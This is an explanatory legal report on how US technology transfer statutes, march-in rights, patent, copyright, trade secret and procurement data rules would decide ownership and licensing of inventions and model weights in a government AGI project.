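# Technology transfer law and a US government AGI project

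## What are technology transfer laws, and why would they matter to a government AGI project?

Technology transfer is the movement of inventions, software, data or know-how from publicly funded research to outside users, usually companies. Federal statutes, most of them from the 1980s, govern it in the United States. They set rules for federal agencies, federal laboratories, and the universities and firms that take federal research money. The rules cover who owns the results, who may license them, and how much effort to put into finding commercial uses. The best-known statute, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, lets a university patent discoveries it makes with federal grants and license them to, say, a drug company.

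A state AI project would be a government-led effort to build a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, whether officials, a laboratory contractor or a group of companies did the work. If the US government started such a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, its managers might well want to keep tight control of the finished model, if only for security reasons. Technology transfer laws generally favor the opposite, because they exist to move publicly funded technology out of the labs that develop it. Congress did not write them with AGI in mind, and they make few allowances for subject matter. *Public Research and Private Development* (Eisenberg 1996), a legal history of this policy, points out that Congress deliberately chose one set of rules for all agencies and all fields. An AI project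 would therefore start under the same rules as a cancer laboratory, unless Congress or the agency arranged something else.

### Patents, copyright, secrets and licences

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to exploit an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must disclose how it works so that others can improve on it. *Embedding a commitment to equitable global access* traces this bargain to the US Constitution, whose framers preferred that inventors disclose their methods rather than keep them secret.

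Copyright protects expression, such as the text of a computer program, but not the idea the program carries out. It arises as soon as someone writes the work down. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes care to keep confidential, and the protection ends if the secret gets out. AI companies guard the model weights of their best systems as trade secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model.

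Whoever holds title to an invention owns it, and can patent it and decide who else may use it. A licence is permission to use something that belongs to somebody else. The owner can grant a company an exclusive licence, which includes a promise not to license anyone else, or a nonexclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license the company's competitors too. Much of the argument in 1980 was about the difference between exclusive and nonexclusive licences.

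### Why Congress acted in 1980

Federal research spending grew substantially during and after the Second World War, and each agency developed its own way of handling the resulting inventions. The funding agency typically took the patent and licensed it as it saw fit (Abdulla and Corrigan, 2023, *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends*). A company that wanted to use the invention could usually get a nonexclusive licence. The process for getting an exclusive licence was slow and differed from agency to agency, and according to *Exploring the role of R&D collaborations and non-patent IP policies*, agencies almost never granted one.

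Critics of this system argued that it left good inventions unused. Turning a laboratory invention into a product requires someone to refine it, test it, set up manufacturing and find customers, and any of these steps can fail. Research makes up only about a quarter of the cost of bringing a new product to market, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act*. A company paying the other three quarters wants some assurance that a rival cannot copy the product as soon as it succeeds, and a nonexclusive licence does not provide that assurance.

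Congress was also worried about the economy more broadly. In the opening findings of the Stevenson-Wydler Act, the other technology transfer statute of 1980, it said that American innovation "may be lagging", both by historical standards and compared with other industrial nations. Supporters of the new policy promised jobs and new ideas for US industry. They also wanted American firms, rather than foreign competitors, to profit from American research.

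Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the nuclear submarine programme, disagreed. He told Congress in 1979 that the public had paid for these inventions, so any citizen should be free to use them. Eisenberg develops this objection, arguing that if a firm gets exclusive rights to a publicly funded invention, the public pays twice, in taxes and in monopoly prices. The usual justification for a patent monopoly, that nobody would invent without it, also does not apply when the government has already funded the work.

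Supporters responded by justifying exclusive rights by the cost of developing an invention rather than the cost of inventing it. That argument is reasonable for a drug candidate that still needs years of trials, but it weakens the closer an invention is to market. People can start using a trained AI model more or less as it stands, so the case for exclusive rights seems much weaker there.

### The 28,000 patents

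People in this debate relied heavily on one statistic. In 1976 a Commerce Department official testified that companies had licensed only about 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, and that the rest were "doing no good to anybody". Other witnesses repeated the figure for years, before and after the 1980 laws passed. Abdulla and Corrigan write that the figure "proved difficult to corroborate".

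The larger problem is that the number covers many patents that contractors had already turned down. Eisenberg examined the government's statistical report for 1976, which listed 28,021 unexpired patents in the portfolio. Of these, 17,632 (63%) came from the Department of Defense, which generally let its contractors keep title if they wanted it. So the defence patents in government hands were mostly ones that the firms behind the inventions hadn't wanted. Other firms licensed just 282 of them, fewer than 2%. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was more reluctant to give up title, so it kept more of the promising inventions. Companies had licensed 75 of its 325 patents, or 23%.

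Eisenberg adds that counting licences is a poor way to measure use. A 1968 study for the government conceded that firms commonly used government-owned inventions without a formal licence, and no one counted unpatented discoveries. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* (So, Sampat and colleagues, 2008) adds that most of the 28,000 patents came from research done by companies, so they reveal little about universities or government laboratories.

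Even so, when the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986* (1986) argued for new legislation, it credited the federal laboratories themselves with "over 28,000 patents", of which companies had licensed about 5%. This looks like the 1976 figure, repeated without its origin.

Recipients of federal money still tend to leave the government with inventions that have little commercial potential. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) found that recipients declined title to 21% of the inventions they disclosed between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and that low commercial potential was the reason in 72% of those cases. A government portfolio made up of such inventions will look neglected whatever the government does with it. Its apparent neglect is therefore weak evidence that public ownership buries valuable technology, though it doesn't prove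 the opposite, and the complaint about slow and uncertain licensing is a separate matter. For a state AI project, the relevant comparison is the small health portfolio rather than the big defence one, because no contractor would decline title to a working AGI over doubts about its market.

### The statutes in order

Congress built the system up over about a decade. The main steps were these:

| Year | Law | What it did |
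|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Bayh-Dole Act | Let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep title to inventions they make with federal money |
| 1980 | Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act | Made technology transfer part of the job of federal laboratories |
| 1984 | Amendments to Bayh-Dole | Extended the Act to federal laboratories that universities and other nonprofits run |
| 1986 | Federal Technology Transfer Act | Let laboratories with federal staff sign joint research agreements with companies and negotiate licences |
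| 1989 | National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act | Gave contractor-run laboratories the same power to sign joint research agreements |

The two laws of 1980 work differently. In Eisenberg's reading, Bayh-Dole was meant to take the government out of the process by giving inventions to the people who had made them. Stevenson-Wydler was meant to get agencies more involved when there was no contractor to do the job. Its central command, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of Federal technology*, is that the government "shall strive where appropriate" to transfer its technology. A command that soft is easy to ignore, and in 1986 the Senate committee complained that most of the Act had not been implemented.

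The table leaves out large companies because their position rests on a 1983 presidential memorandum rather than the 1980 text. In it, President Reagan directed agencies to offer all contractors, including large ones, the generous ownership terms that Bayh-Dole had reserved for nonprofits and small businesses. Congress endorsed this the next year. Since the leading AI developers are large companies, the memorandum could matter more to them than the statute does.

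One stated purpose of the 1989 Act was to enhance national security by promoting technology transfer from contractor-run laboratories to American industry. The Act gave the nuclear weapons laboratories a technology transfer mission, according to *Technology Innovation* (1991), a compilation of the legislation by the Federal Laboratory Consortium for Technology Transfer. Congress added that transfer should be consistent with the laboratories' missions, especially their national security work.

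### Three ways to set up the project

Which of these rules would apply to a state AI project depends mostly on who employs the people doing the work.

The government could hire the researchers itself and put them in a laboratory that it owns and operates. Stevenson-Wydler and the 1986 Act would then apply directly. The agency would ordinarily hold the patents on what its employees invented and decide whether to license them. The laboratory could also sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with an outside partner, and promise that partner rights to future inventions. Works that federal employees wrote as part of their duties would get no copyright protection in the United States.

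The government could also own the site and the computers and pay someone else to run them, as it does with the nuclear weapons laboratories. The scientists there work for the operating contractor, which can be a university, nonprofit or company, rather than the government. Since 1984, nonprofit operators have been able to keep title to their laboratory's inventions, within limits. So the laboratory has the duties of a federal laboratory, but its inventions may belong to an organisation with its own interests.

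The last possibility is to pay AI companies to do the work themselves. If the money came through a funding agreement, which is a federal contract, grant or cooperative agreement for research, Bayh-Dole and the 1983 memorandum would set the default terms, and the company would normally keep title to its inventions. An agency can also use an other transaction agreement, a federal research agreement outside those categories whose intellectual property terms are open to negotiation. The duty to transfer technology applies to federal laboratories, so a company training a model in its own data centre would not have that duty, though it would have commercial reasons to sell what it had built.

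Suppose the same team trained the same model in each of these settings. In the federally staffed laboratory, a proposal to license the inventions behind the model would go to an official for a decision. At the contractor-run site, the operator might own those inventions and have a licensing office looking for customers. The company would plan to sell access to the model, and officials who wanted to prevent that would need a contract term or some other legal power. A real project could easily combine all of these settings. For example, a national laboratory could supply the computers while AI companies supplied staff and models under a CRADA.

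### Who has proposed such a project, and what exists

The most prominent proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The Commission has a reputation for hawkish recommendations, as XM's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* notes. The first key recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

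Despite its name, the project the Commission outlined looks more like a very large procurement than a secret government laboratory. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies the "DX" rating, so that the project would get national priority. Those measures cover money and materials, but not who would own the resulting system. Under ordinary contract rules, the companies would have a strong claim to the inventions in it.

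Others have since argued for government control by different routes. In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called for taking AI out of the hands of "oligarchs". The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a Senate bill (S. 4825) that would make certain AI companies give a 50% equity stake, with voting rights and board seats, to a public wealth fund. President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes with the industry, though no details were public as of July. A government shareholding would not by itself bring a company under the technology transfer statutes, because they apply to research that the government pays for or performs.

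In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues against government control or ownership of AI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

As of early December 2026, the government has not announced a programme of the kind the Commission wanted. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as a national initiative to build a scientific platform. Its director, Darío Gil, talks about an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

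The Department of Energy now uses more ambitious language for its AI work. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the latest awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The Mission does not look like an attempt to build a single general system, though the phrase could suggest one because "superintelligence" usually means something beyond AGI. The Department applies the term to science and has spread the first year's work over 297 projects. The Mission does already tie government research to private partners on a large scale. The Department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the value of its public-private partnerships in the billions.

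## Who would own inventions made in the project?

Under the standard terms of the Bayh-Dole Act, a university or company that made inventions with federal research money would usually own them if it met a series of deadlines. The government would get a free licence, and the funding agency could make the owner license the inventions to others, though no agency has ever used this power. These terms apply to inventions in the patent-law sense, a description that fits a new training method much better than a trained model.

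### Which inventions count

The Act covers every "subject invention", meaning one that a contractor conceived, or first made to work, in research under a funding agreement. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that an invention can fall under the Act even if the idea came before the grant. If an AI company thought up a training method with its own money but first got it working under a federal contract, the method would be a subject invention.

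A federal appeals court read the definition broadly in February 2024, in *University of South Florida v. United States*. The university owned a patent on genetically modified mice for Alzheimer's research, and it sued the government because a government contractor was producing and using such mice. The government argued that it already had a licence because federal money had paid for the invention. The money came from a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant to the Mayo Clinic, which passed some of it to the university under a subcontract. But the university's scientists had first made the invention work months before that subcontract took effect.

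The court decided this timing didn't matter, because the university had accepted grant money for the earlier work. The invention therefore fell under the Act, and the government had its licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Hints at the Scope of Government's License Rights* (2024), the judges thought it common for scientists to start work before anyone has signed the subcontract.

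A government AI project put together in a hurry would probably start the same way. If federal money later paid for those first months, the inventions from them would fall under the Act too. But the ruling does not cover work that no federal award paid for. Foley & Lardner advise companies to build their key intellectual property with non-federal money first, which the leading AI companies can easily afford to do. The project could therefore rely on many inventions that the companies own outright, free of the Act's conditions.

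The two kinds of invention could be hard to tell apart. The Government Accountability Office's *Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that some patents on federally funded inventions leave out the federal support or describe it wrongly. A frontier model combines many techniques from different years and budgets, so the records would need to be unusually good.

### From invention to patent

The contractor's duties come from *Disposition of rights*, section 202 of the U.S. Code's patent title, and from Commerce Department regulations that set more exact deadlines.

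| Step | Usual deadline | If the contractor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the invention to the funding agency | Two months after the inventor reports it in writing to the contractor's patent staff | The agency may take title |
| Elect to keep title | Two years after disclosure | The agency may take title |
| File a first patent application | One year after election | The agency may take title |
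| File a full application, if the first was provisional | Ten months after the provisional one | The agency may take title |
| Report on use of the invention | Once a year, if the agency asks | No automatic loss of title |

A provisional application is a cheap placeholder that secures an early filing date. The contractor must also mention the government's support in the patent. If it decides to abandon the patent, it must tell the agency at least 60 days before the relevant deadline so that the government can take over.

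Publication shortens these deadlines. Under US patent law, an inventor who publishes or sells an invention generally has one year to apply for a patent. The contractor must file before that year ends, and the agency can move the deadline for electing title to 60 days before then. AI researchers who post their results quickly would often face the shorter deadlines.

These rules make it hard for a contractor to own an invention and keep it secret. A contractor that elects title also agrees to file for a patent, and patents publicly disclose how inventions work. If a company wanted to keep a training method as a trade secret, and so declined title or never filed, the government could claim the invention, though it doesn't have to and may have little interest in doing so.

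### How well contractors comply

In its April 2026 report on invention disclosure, GAO looked at roughly 50,000 inventions that funding recipients had reported to 30 agencies over five fiscal years. The recipients had elected title to about 56% of the inventions and were still deciding on another 18%. Large companies turned down title most often, in 28% of cases, while small companies did so in 8%. Large organisations may be more selective partly because they know more about the alternatives, including copyright and trade secrets. Some recipients told GAO that they preferred those alternatives for software in particular, and AI companies would probably prefer them too.

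Contractors can usually get the deadlines extended. Agencies approved 91% of requests for more time to elect title between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, and there is no limit on how much time a contractor can ask for. Some agencies took a long time to reply. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, received 30 requests and took an average of 460 days to answer. Staff at one university said they treated the lack of a reply as approval.

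Recipients complained most about the paperwork. Requirements differed between agencies, and one university hired an extra full-time employee to handle the annual reports on use. But a group representing small businesses told GAO that reporting was not a significant obstacle to getting products to market.

Nobody knows how many inventions go unreported. Most agencies use a shared online system called iEdison, which gives contractors no way to report that an award produced no inventions. An official with an empty record can't tell whether the contractor had nothing to disclose or forgot to disclose it. As of June 2025, the Defense Department had no central process for tracking the inventions it funded. If the department ran a government AI project through many separate contracts, it might not have a complete list of the inventions it had rights in.

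### What the government gets in return

When a contractor keeps title, the government receives a nonexclusive licence that is free, permanent and worldwide. The government can use the invention itself or have someone else use it on its behalf. Officials could therefore hire a rival AI company to apply the owner's training method to government work, and the owner could not use its patent to stop them. The rival would still need the owner's permission to use the method for its own commercial customers.

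Foley & Lardner note that the licence often has little effect, because the government rarely competes in commercial markets, but that it can lower a patent's value considerably when the government is the main customer. This would apply to a military AI system. The licence only gives the government permission to use a patented invention. The data rights in the contract determine whether the government also receives the code, the training data and the weights.

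The Act also favors American manufacturing. Under section 204 (U.S. Code, 2011), the owner can give a company exclusive rights to use or sell the invention in the United States only if that company agrees to make the resulting products substantially in the country. According to FindLaw's *Preference for United States industry* (2024), the agency can waive this condition if the owner shows either that it made reasonable but unsuccessful efforts to find a licensee who would manufacture in the United States, or that manufacturing there isn't commercially feasible.

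Congress was plainly thinking of factories, and it is unclear what manufacturing an AI model would mean. The most natural reading seems to be training it in an American data centre. Even then, the rule would affect where a licensee made the model but not who could buy it, so it would do little to keep a powerful system out of foreign hands.

Universities and other nonprofits face further conditions. They generally need the agency's approval to transfer ownership of an invention, and they must give small businesses preference when licensing one, unless a reasonable inquiry shows that this isn't feasible. A nonprofit that made inventions for the project would therefore first have to look for small businesses to license them to. This is one of the few provisions in the Act that steer inventions towards a particular kind of outside user.

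### Large companies and the Energy Department

President Reagan's 1983 memorandum, not the Act, extended these terms to large companies, as far as the law allowed. Reagan repeated the policy in a 1987 executive order, and the Commerce Department's regulations now cover companies of any size. Under section 210 of the patent title, funding agreements with large companies must also include the government licence and march-in rights.

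Large companies therefore have a weaker claim than universities do. A president could withdraw the policy and have officials rewrite the regulations, but only Congress could repeal the universities' statutory right.

The Energy Department is different because the presidential memorandum applied only as far as the law allowed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Act of 1974 give the government title to inventions made under the department's contracts. Bayh-Dole overrides those laws for nonprofits and small businesses, but a presidential memorandum cannot, so large companies still do not get title by default and have to ask the department for a waiver.

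The department usually expects to grant a waiver to the companies that run its laboratories. *Patents, Data, and Copyrights*, a part of its contracting rules, requires officials to put the more generous patent clause in any solicitation that includes technology transfer and that a large business might win, to reflect "the waiver that will likely be granted". The main exception is for sites that work primarily on nuclear weapons or naval reactors, where the government takes title no matter who the operator is.

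According to GAO's figures, the department kept title to only 97 of the inventions reported in iEdison from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, less than 1% of the total it had funded. This low share probably overstates how freely the department grants waivers, since many of the inventions must have come from universities and other recipients that didn't need one.

Still, the starting point could be useful to a state AI project, because the department could own what a large company invented for it by declining the waiver. The department's laboratory operating contracts also give the government a "facilities license" to use any invention embodied in the facility, including ones the operator brought from elsewhere. A departing operator therefore could not use its patents to shut down the project's computers.

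### March-in rights

March-in rights let the funding agency require the owner of a subject invention, or its exclusive licensee, to license it to someone else on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. The agency must first establish at least one of four grounds.

The most important ground for an AI project is non-use. An agency can march in if the owner has not taken effective steps towards "practical application" of the invention and is not expected to within a reasonable time. Under the Act's definition, a process such as a training method meets this standard only if somebody is using it and its benefits are available to the public on reasonable terms, to the extent that laws and regulations permit.

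The Act therefore treats leaving an invention unused as a fault, even if the owner has met every deadline. A company that used a training method only for internal research would be using it, but would struggle to show that the public was benefiting. The reference to laws and regulations should protect a company that the government has forbidden to release an invention, but the Act makes no exception for a company that decides for itself that an invention is too dangerous to sell.

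An agency can also march in to meet health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying. If a company patented a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and refused to share it, for example, an agency could use this ground to get the technique to other developers. But an agency could not use it to stop anyone from using a hazardous technique, because march-in can only produce another licence.

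Another ground applies when federal regulations set requirements for public use and the owner isn't reasonably meeting them. For example, if a regulation required AI developers to include a safeguard that one company had patented, the agency might march in so that other developers could comply.

The remaining ground enforces the preference for US manufacturing. It applies if the owner granted exclusive US rights without getting either the required promise to manufacture in the United States or a waiver, or if the licensee broke that promise.

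The march-in procedure is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024), an agency first notifies the contractor and may consult it informally. If the agency wants to continue, it gives formal notice and gathers evidence in closed proceedings. The contractor can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims, and in cases about non-use or public use, the agency's order has no effect until the appeals are over. Training methods can go out of date quickly, so a rival might no longer need the licence by the time it wins one.

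In more than 40 years, no agency has used its march-in rights. GAO counts about a dozen petitions, most of them about the price of drugs and other medical technologies. Agencies rejected them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance and drew on patents from federally funded research at the University of California. The Department of Health and Human Services refused to act in 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given how long the proceedings take and how little time the patents had left.

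People disagree about whether "reasonable terms" includes a reasonable price. NIH has held that price alone cannot justify march-in if patients can get the product. In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed to rule out march-in based only on price, but it left this out of the final rule. In 2023 NIST issued draft guidance that would let agencies consider price. More than 90% of the roughly 52,000 comments supported the draft, although nearly all were copies of a few form letters. GAO reported that, as of December 2025, NIST had no timeline for finishing the guidance.

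If price does count, a company that sold its model to a few customers at very high prices would be exposed. Under NIH's reading, the company would probably be safe because its model would be on the market.

No court has reviewed a march-in order, so all of this is partly guesswork. Several people GAO consulted thought the power was still useful because the threat of it encourages owners to commercialise. But only the funding agency can use it. A competitor or campaign group can petition the agency, which can refuse. In a government AI project, the agency that wanted the technology kept secret would normally also decide whether to punish non-use. The non-use ground is therefore a real risk mainly for a contractor that withholds technology against the agency's wishes, rather than at its request.

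### The letter to Harvard

The government has come closest to using these powers in a political dispute. On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president, accusing the university of breaking the rules on its federally funded patents. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reported that Lutnick announced an "immediate comprehensive review". According to CBS News' *Trump administration threatens to take Harvard's patents*, he threatened to license the patents to third parties or to take title where Harvard had not complied.

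According to Torre (2025), *Potential Changes To Enforcement Under The Bayh-Dole Act*, Lutnick was concerned that Harvard had failed to disclose inventions and elect title on time, ignored the preference for US manufacturing, and not taken effective steps towards practical application. He also demanded a full list of the university's federally funded patents. Harvard disputed the allegations.

The letter combined two different powers. March-in would leave Harvard as the owner and add a licensee, while an owner that misses a deadline can lose its title. Losing title is the more serious threat, and it doesn't require any of the four march-in grounds.

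The letter was weak as a march-in notice. Quarles & Brady's *March-In Rights Revisited* points out that only the agency that funded an invention can start the process, and that none seemed to have done so. The agency must also give written notice that it is considering march-in and try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, its formal notice must set out the facts and the field of use for the proposed licence. JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* explains that Lutnick did not follow this procedure. The Stanford law professor Lisa Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that the administration had offered no legal theory and that its motive was clearly political.

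Neither Harvard nor the Trump administration appears to have announced an outcome to the patent threat. GAO wrote in February 2026 that agencies had never exercised march-in rights. The wider dispute was before a federal appeals court in October 2026, where the two sides argued about research funding and international enrolment (Moody, 2026, *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*). The administration had not rescinded the draft guidance on prices when the American Institute of Physics (AIP) covered the patent threat.

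The episode gives AI companies a reason to keep careful records. Agencies have been relaxed about late paperwork for years, but an administration angry with a contractor for some other reason can look for missed deadlines. It could use them to demand access to a technology just as easily as to punish a university.

### Other transaction agreements

The Act applies only to funding agreements, so other transaction agreements fall outside it and the parties negotiate their own intellectual property terms. GAO is a little more cautious and writes that such agreements "may not be subject" to the Act. In practice, ownership depends on the text of the particular agreement, since the parties can copy the Bayh-Dole terms into it.

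This freedom could help either side. The agency might bargain for ownership of every invention and a promise of secrecy, with no duty to patent or commercialise anything. A company in a strong bargaining position might instead keep all its rights and refuse both the government licence and march-in. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so officials could not count on getting the terms they wanted. They would have to negotiate for a free licence that they would have received automatically under Bayh-Dole.

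### An example: a new training method

Suppose a large AI company working under a Defense Department research contract invents a method that halves the cost of training a model. The company had the idea earlier but first gets the method to work under the contract, so the method is a subject invention. On 1 March 2027, an engineer reports it in writing to the company's patent staff.

The company then has until 1 May 2027 to disclose the method to the department. If it discloses the method that day, it can wait until 1 May 2029 to elect title and until 1 May 2030 to file a provisional patent application, with the full application due by 1 March 2031. But if its researchers publish the method on 1 June 2027, the company has to file by 1 June 2028, and the department can require it to elect title by 2 April 2028.

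If the company meets its deadlines, it owns the method. It can use the method in its own products, license it, or keep competitors from using it. The department can use it without paying, and so can another AI company when it is working on the department's behalf. With a different kind of award, the same invention could have a different owner:

| Award | Who owns the method | Who else may use it | Who can force a licence |
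|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract with a large company | The company, if it elects title | The government and firms working for it | The Defense Department, through march-in |
| Grant to a university | The university, if it elects title | The government and firms working for it | The funding agency, through march-in |
| Energy Department laboratory contract with a large company, no waiver | The government | Anyone the government licenses | Nobody needs to, because the government decides as owner |
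| Other transaction agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Depends on the agreement | Nobody, unless the agreement provides for it |

If the company in the first row keeps the method to itself, a competitor could petition the Defense Department to march in. The department could decide that the company isn't making the benefits available to the public. But it could also prefer that the company keep the method to itself, and the competitor would have no obvious way to compel the department to march in.

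If the department marched in and won the appeals, the competitor would get a licence to use the patented method on reasonable terms, but it would not get the company's code, model weights or help from the company's engineers. March-in also does not cover inventions that the company made entirely with its own money. If the new method only worked well with several of those inventions, the licence might not be worth much.

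## Do these laws cover trained AI models?

Bayh-Dole would cover some of the inventions behind a trained model but would not determine who gets the model. The Act "only applies to the allocation of patent rights", according to the Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations* (2022), which set intellectual property terms for some of the department's subcontractors. Most of a frontier model's value lies in its weights, its training code and data, and its engineers' know-how. Copyright and trade secret law protect some of these, but in a government project the contract would usually matter more.

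### Patents and AI inventors

A new training method or architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts) can be patentable. Google, for example, has a US patent on the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. But US courts reject patents on abstract ideas and mathematical formulas, so an applicant has to claim a specific technical improvement. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so they probably can't be patented.

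Patents also need human inventors, which could be a problem for a project that used AI systems to do its research. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), only a natural person can be an inventor, and an AI system is a tool like laboratory equipment. The person must have conceived the invention, meaning they had "a specific, settled idea" of the solution rather than a general goal or research plan. A researcher who asked an AI system for a cheaper way to train models, and got back a complete method, might not qualify as its inventor because they might have had only a goal.

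The guidance replaced a 2024 version that applied the test for joint human inventors to work done with AI. It probably won't stop many weak applications, because the office generally presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. Patents would face a harder test in court, where the guidance isn't binding. The law firm Nixon Peabody expects defendants in patent cases to argue that no human made the invention, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The firm warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent, and suggests considering trade secrecy for inventions with no clear human inventor.

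Bayh-Dole could cover less of an AGI project's research as the project hands more of it to AI systems. The Act defines an invention as something that is or may be patentable. If no person conceived a training method, it probably isn't a subject invention, and the government would get neither its free licence nor march-in rights.

### Copyright in code and weights

Programmers get copyright in the training code they write, but it is unsettled whether anyone gets copyright in a model's weights. US law requires a human author and at least a little creativity, and nobody chooses the individual weights. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors on its training data.

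One can argue that copyright covers a model's weights, because people choose the data, architecture and training objectives, and the weights work as part of a computer program, which copyright protects. The argument against looks somewhat stronger, since choosing the inputs to a process isn't the same as writing its output. But a court might find enough human choice to protect a model that engineers had shaped closely.

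Whether copyright covers model weights matters most once copies are in circulation. Developers who publish weights for anyone to download, known as an open-weight release, often attach conditions. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, those conditions are ordinary contract terms, and someone who got a copy from a third party without agreeing to the terms might be free to ignore them.

Section 105 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code (17 U.S.C. 105) denies US copyright to anything federal employees prepare as part of their official duties. For example, the official file of a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Source code Harmonization And Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), carries a notice that section 105 puts the file in the public domain. Training code that federal researchers wrote as part of their duties would also have no US copyright. Neither would the weights of the models they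 trained, even if courts decided that weights can be copyrighted.

An agency could keep its code and weights on a secure server indefinitely, even if they are in the public domain. If public domain code or weights leaked, nobody could use US copyright to stop people from copying them, so the agency would have to rely on secrecy laws. The government can own copyrights that others assign to it, so it could have more legal control over a contractor's code than over its own employees' code.

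### Trade secrets

Trade secrecy fits weights much better. It requires neither a human author nor an inventor. An AI company can keep a model secret and still sell access to it over the internet, or give the weights to a cloud provider under a confidentiality agreement.

Trade secret law does not stop competitors from working out the same techniques independently. But it has no equivalent of march-in, and an owner can keep a secret unused for as long as it likes. Bayh-Dole would therefore put no pressure on a company to license weights it kept secret, even if the Act covered several inventions the company had used in training.

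### What the government gets under its contracts

An agency that pays for a model can also get rights through the data clauses in its contract. Under the general procurement rules, these rights depend mostly on whether the contractor first produced the material under the contract, while under the defence rules they depend mostly on who paid to develop it.

| Software | General procurement rules | Defence procurement rules |
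|---|---|---|
| The government paid for all of it | Unlimited rights, or a narrower licence if the contractor gets permission to claim copyright | Unlimited rights |
| The government and the contractor both paid | Usually the same, if the contractor first produced it under the contract | Government purpose rights, normally for five years, then unlimited rights |
| The contractor paid for all of it | Restricted rights, and the contractor can often withhold it | Restricted rights |
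| Commercial software | Usually the seller's standard licence | Usually the seller's standard licence |

Unlimited rights let the government use the software for any purpose, publish it, and allow others to do the same. With government purpose rights, the government can share the software with other contractors for government work but can't let them sell it commercially. Restricted rights cover little more than running the software and making backups.

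A frontier developer would have good reason to call its model commercial software. Companies already sell such models to the public, and a government version with minor changes could well count as the same kind of product. The agency would then get roughly what any large customer gets, which usually doesn't include the weights. New terms for ordinary AI purchases do not seem aimed at this problem. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to a clause that the General Services Administration made mandatory in its new AI contracts from 19 October, and the reactions mostly concerned government data and tests for ideological bias.

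If a contract gives the government unlimited rights in a model but doesn't require the company to deliver the weights, the government may not have a copy to use. The company has an interest in providing access to the model instead of the weights.

It is unclear whether a model's weights count as software or as a database. The defence definitions in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023) describe a computer program as instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform an operation. They exclude databases, which are collections of data that a computer can process, from software. Weights resemble a database because they are stored numbers, but they also resemble a program because the model's behaviour comes mostly from them. Officials could avoid the argument by naming weights in the contract, and the Genesis Mission's rules already define the term "AI Artifact".

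### The Energy Department's laboratory clause

Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so the department's data clause could matter a great deal to a government AI project. According to *Patents, Data, and Copyrights*, officials must use this clause (DEAR 970.5227-2) in laboratory contracts that have technology transfer as a mission, and all new laboratory contracts must have that mission. The same wording appears in the *FFDG Prime Contract*, the agreement for running Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago.

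The Department of Energy's current text, *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), gives the government ownership of all technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract, and lets it demand copies. The definition of data is broad enough that the government should own a model's weights whether they count as software or as a database. A nonprofit operator could therefore own the patents on a new training method while the government owns the model trained with it.

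Once the contractor has met its data obligations, it can still use the data for its own purposes, subject to the contract's security and patent terms. The only technology the clause excludes from this right by name is uranium enrichment. If the department wanted to stop an operator from using AGI weights in its own business, it could presumably add them to the exclusion.

**Licensing the software.** A contractor that wants to license software commercially needs permission to claim copyright in it. The contractor must tell the department's patent counsel whether the software is under export control, and that it plans to commercialise the software within five years, or later if it can justify the delay. The patent counsel is supposed to try to reply within 60 days. Permission automatically covers later minor versions, such as bug fixes, but a newly trained model would probably need fresh approval.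 Software from a CRADA follows the terms of that agreement instead.

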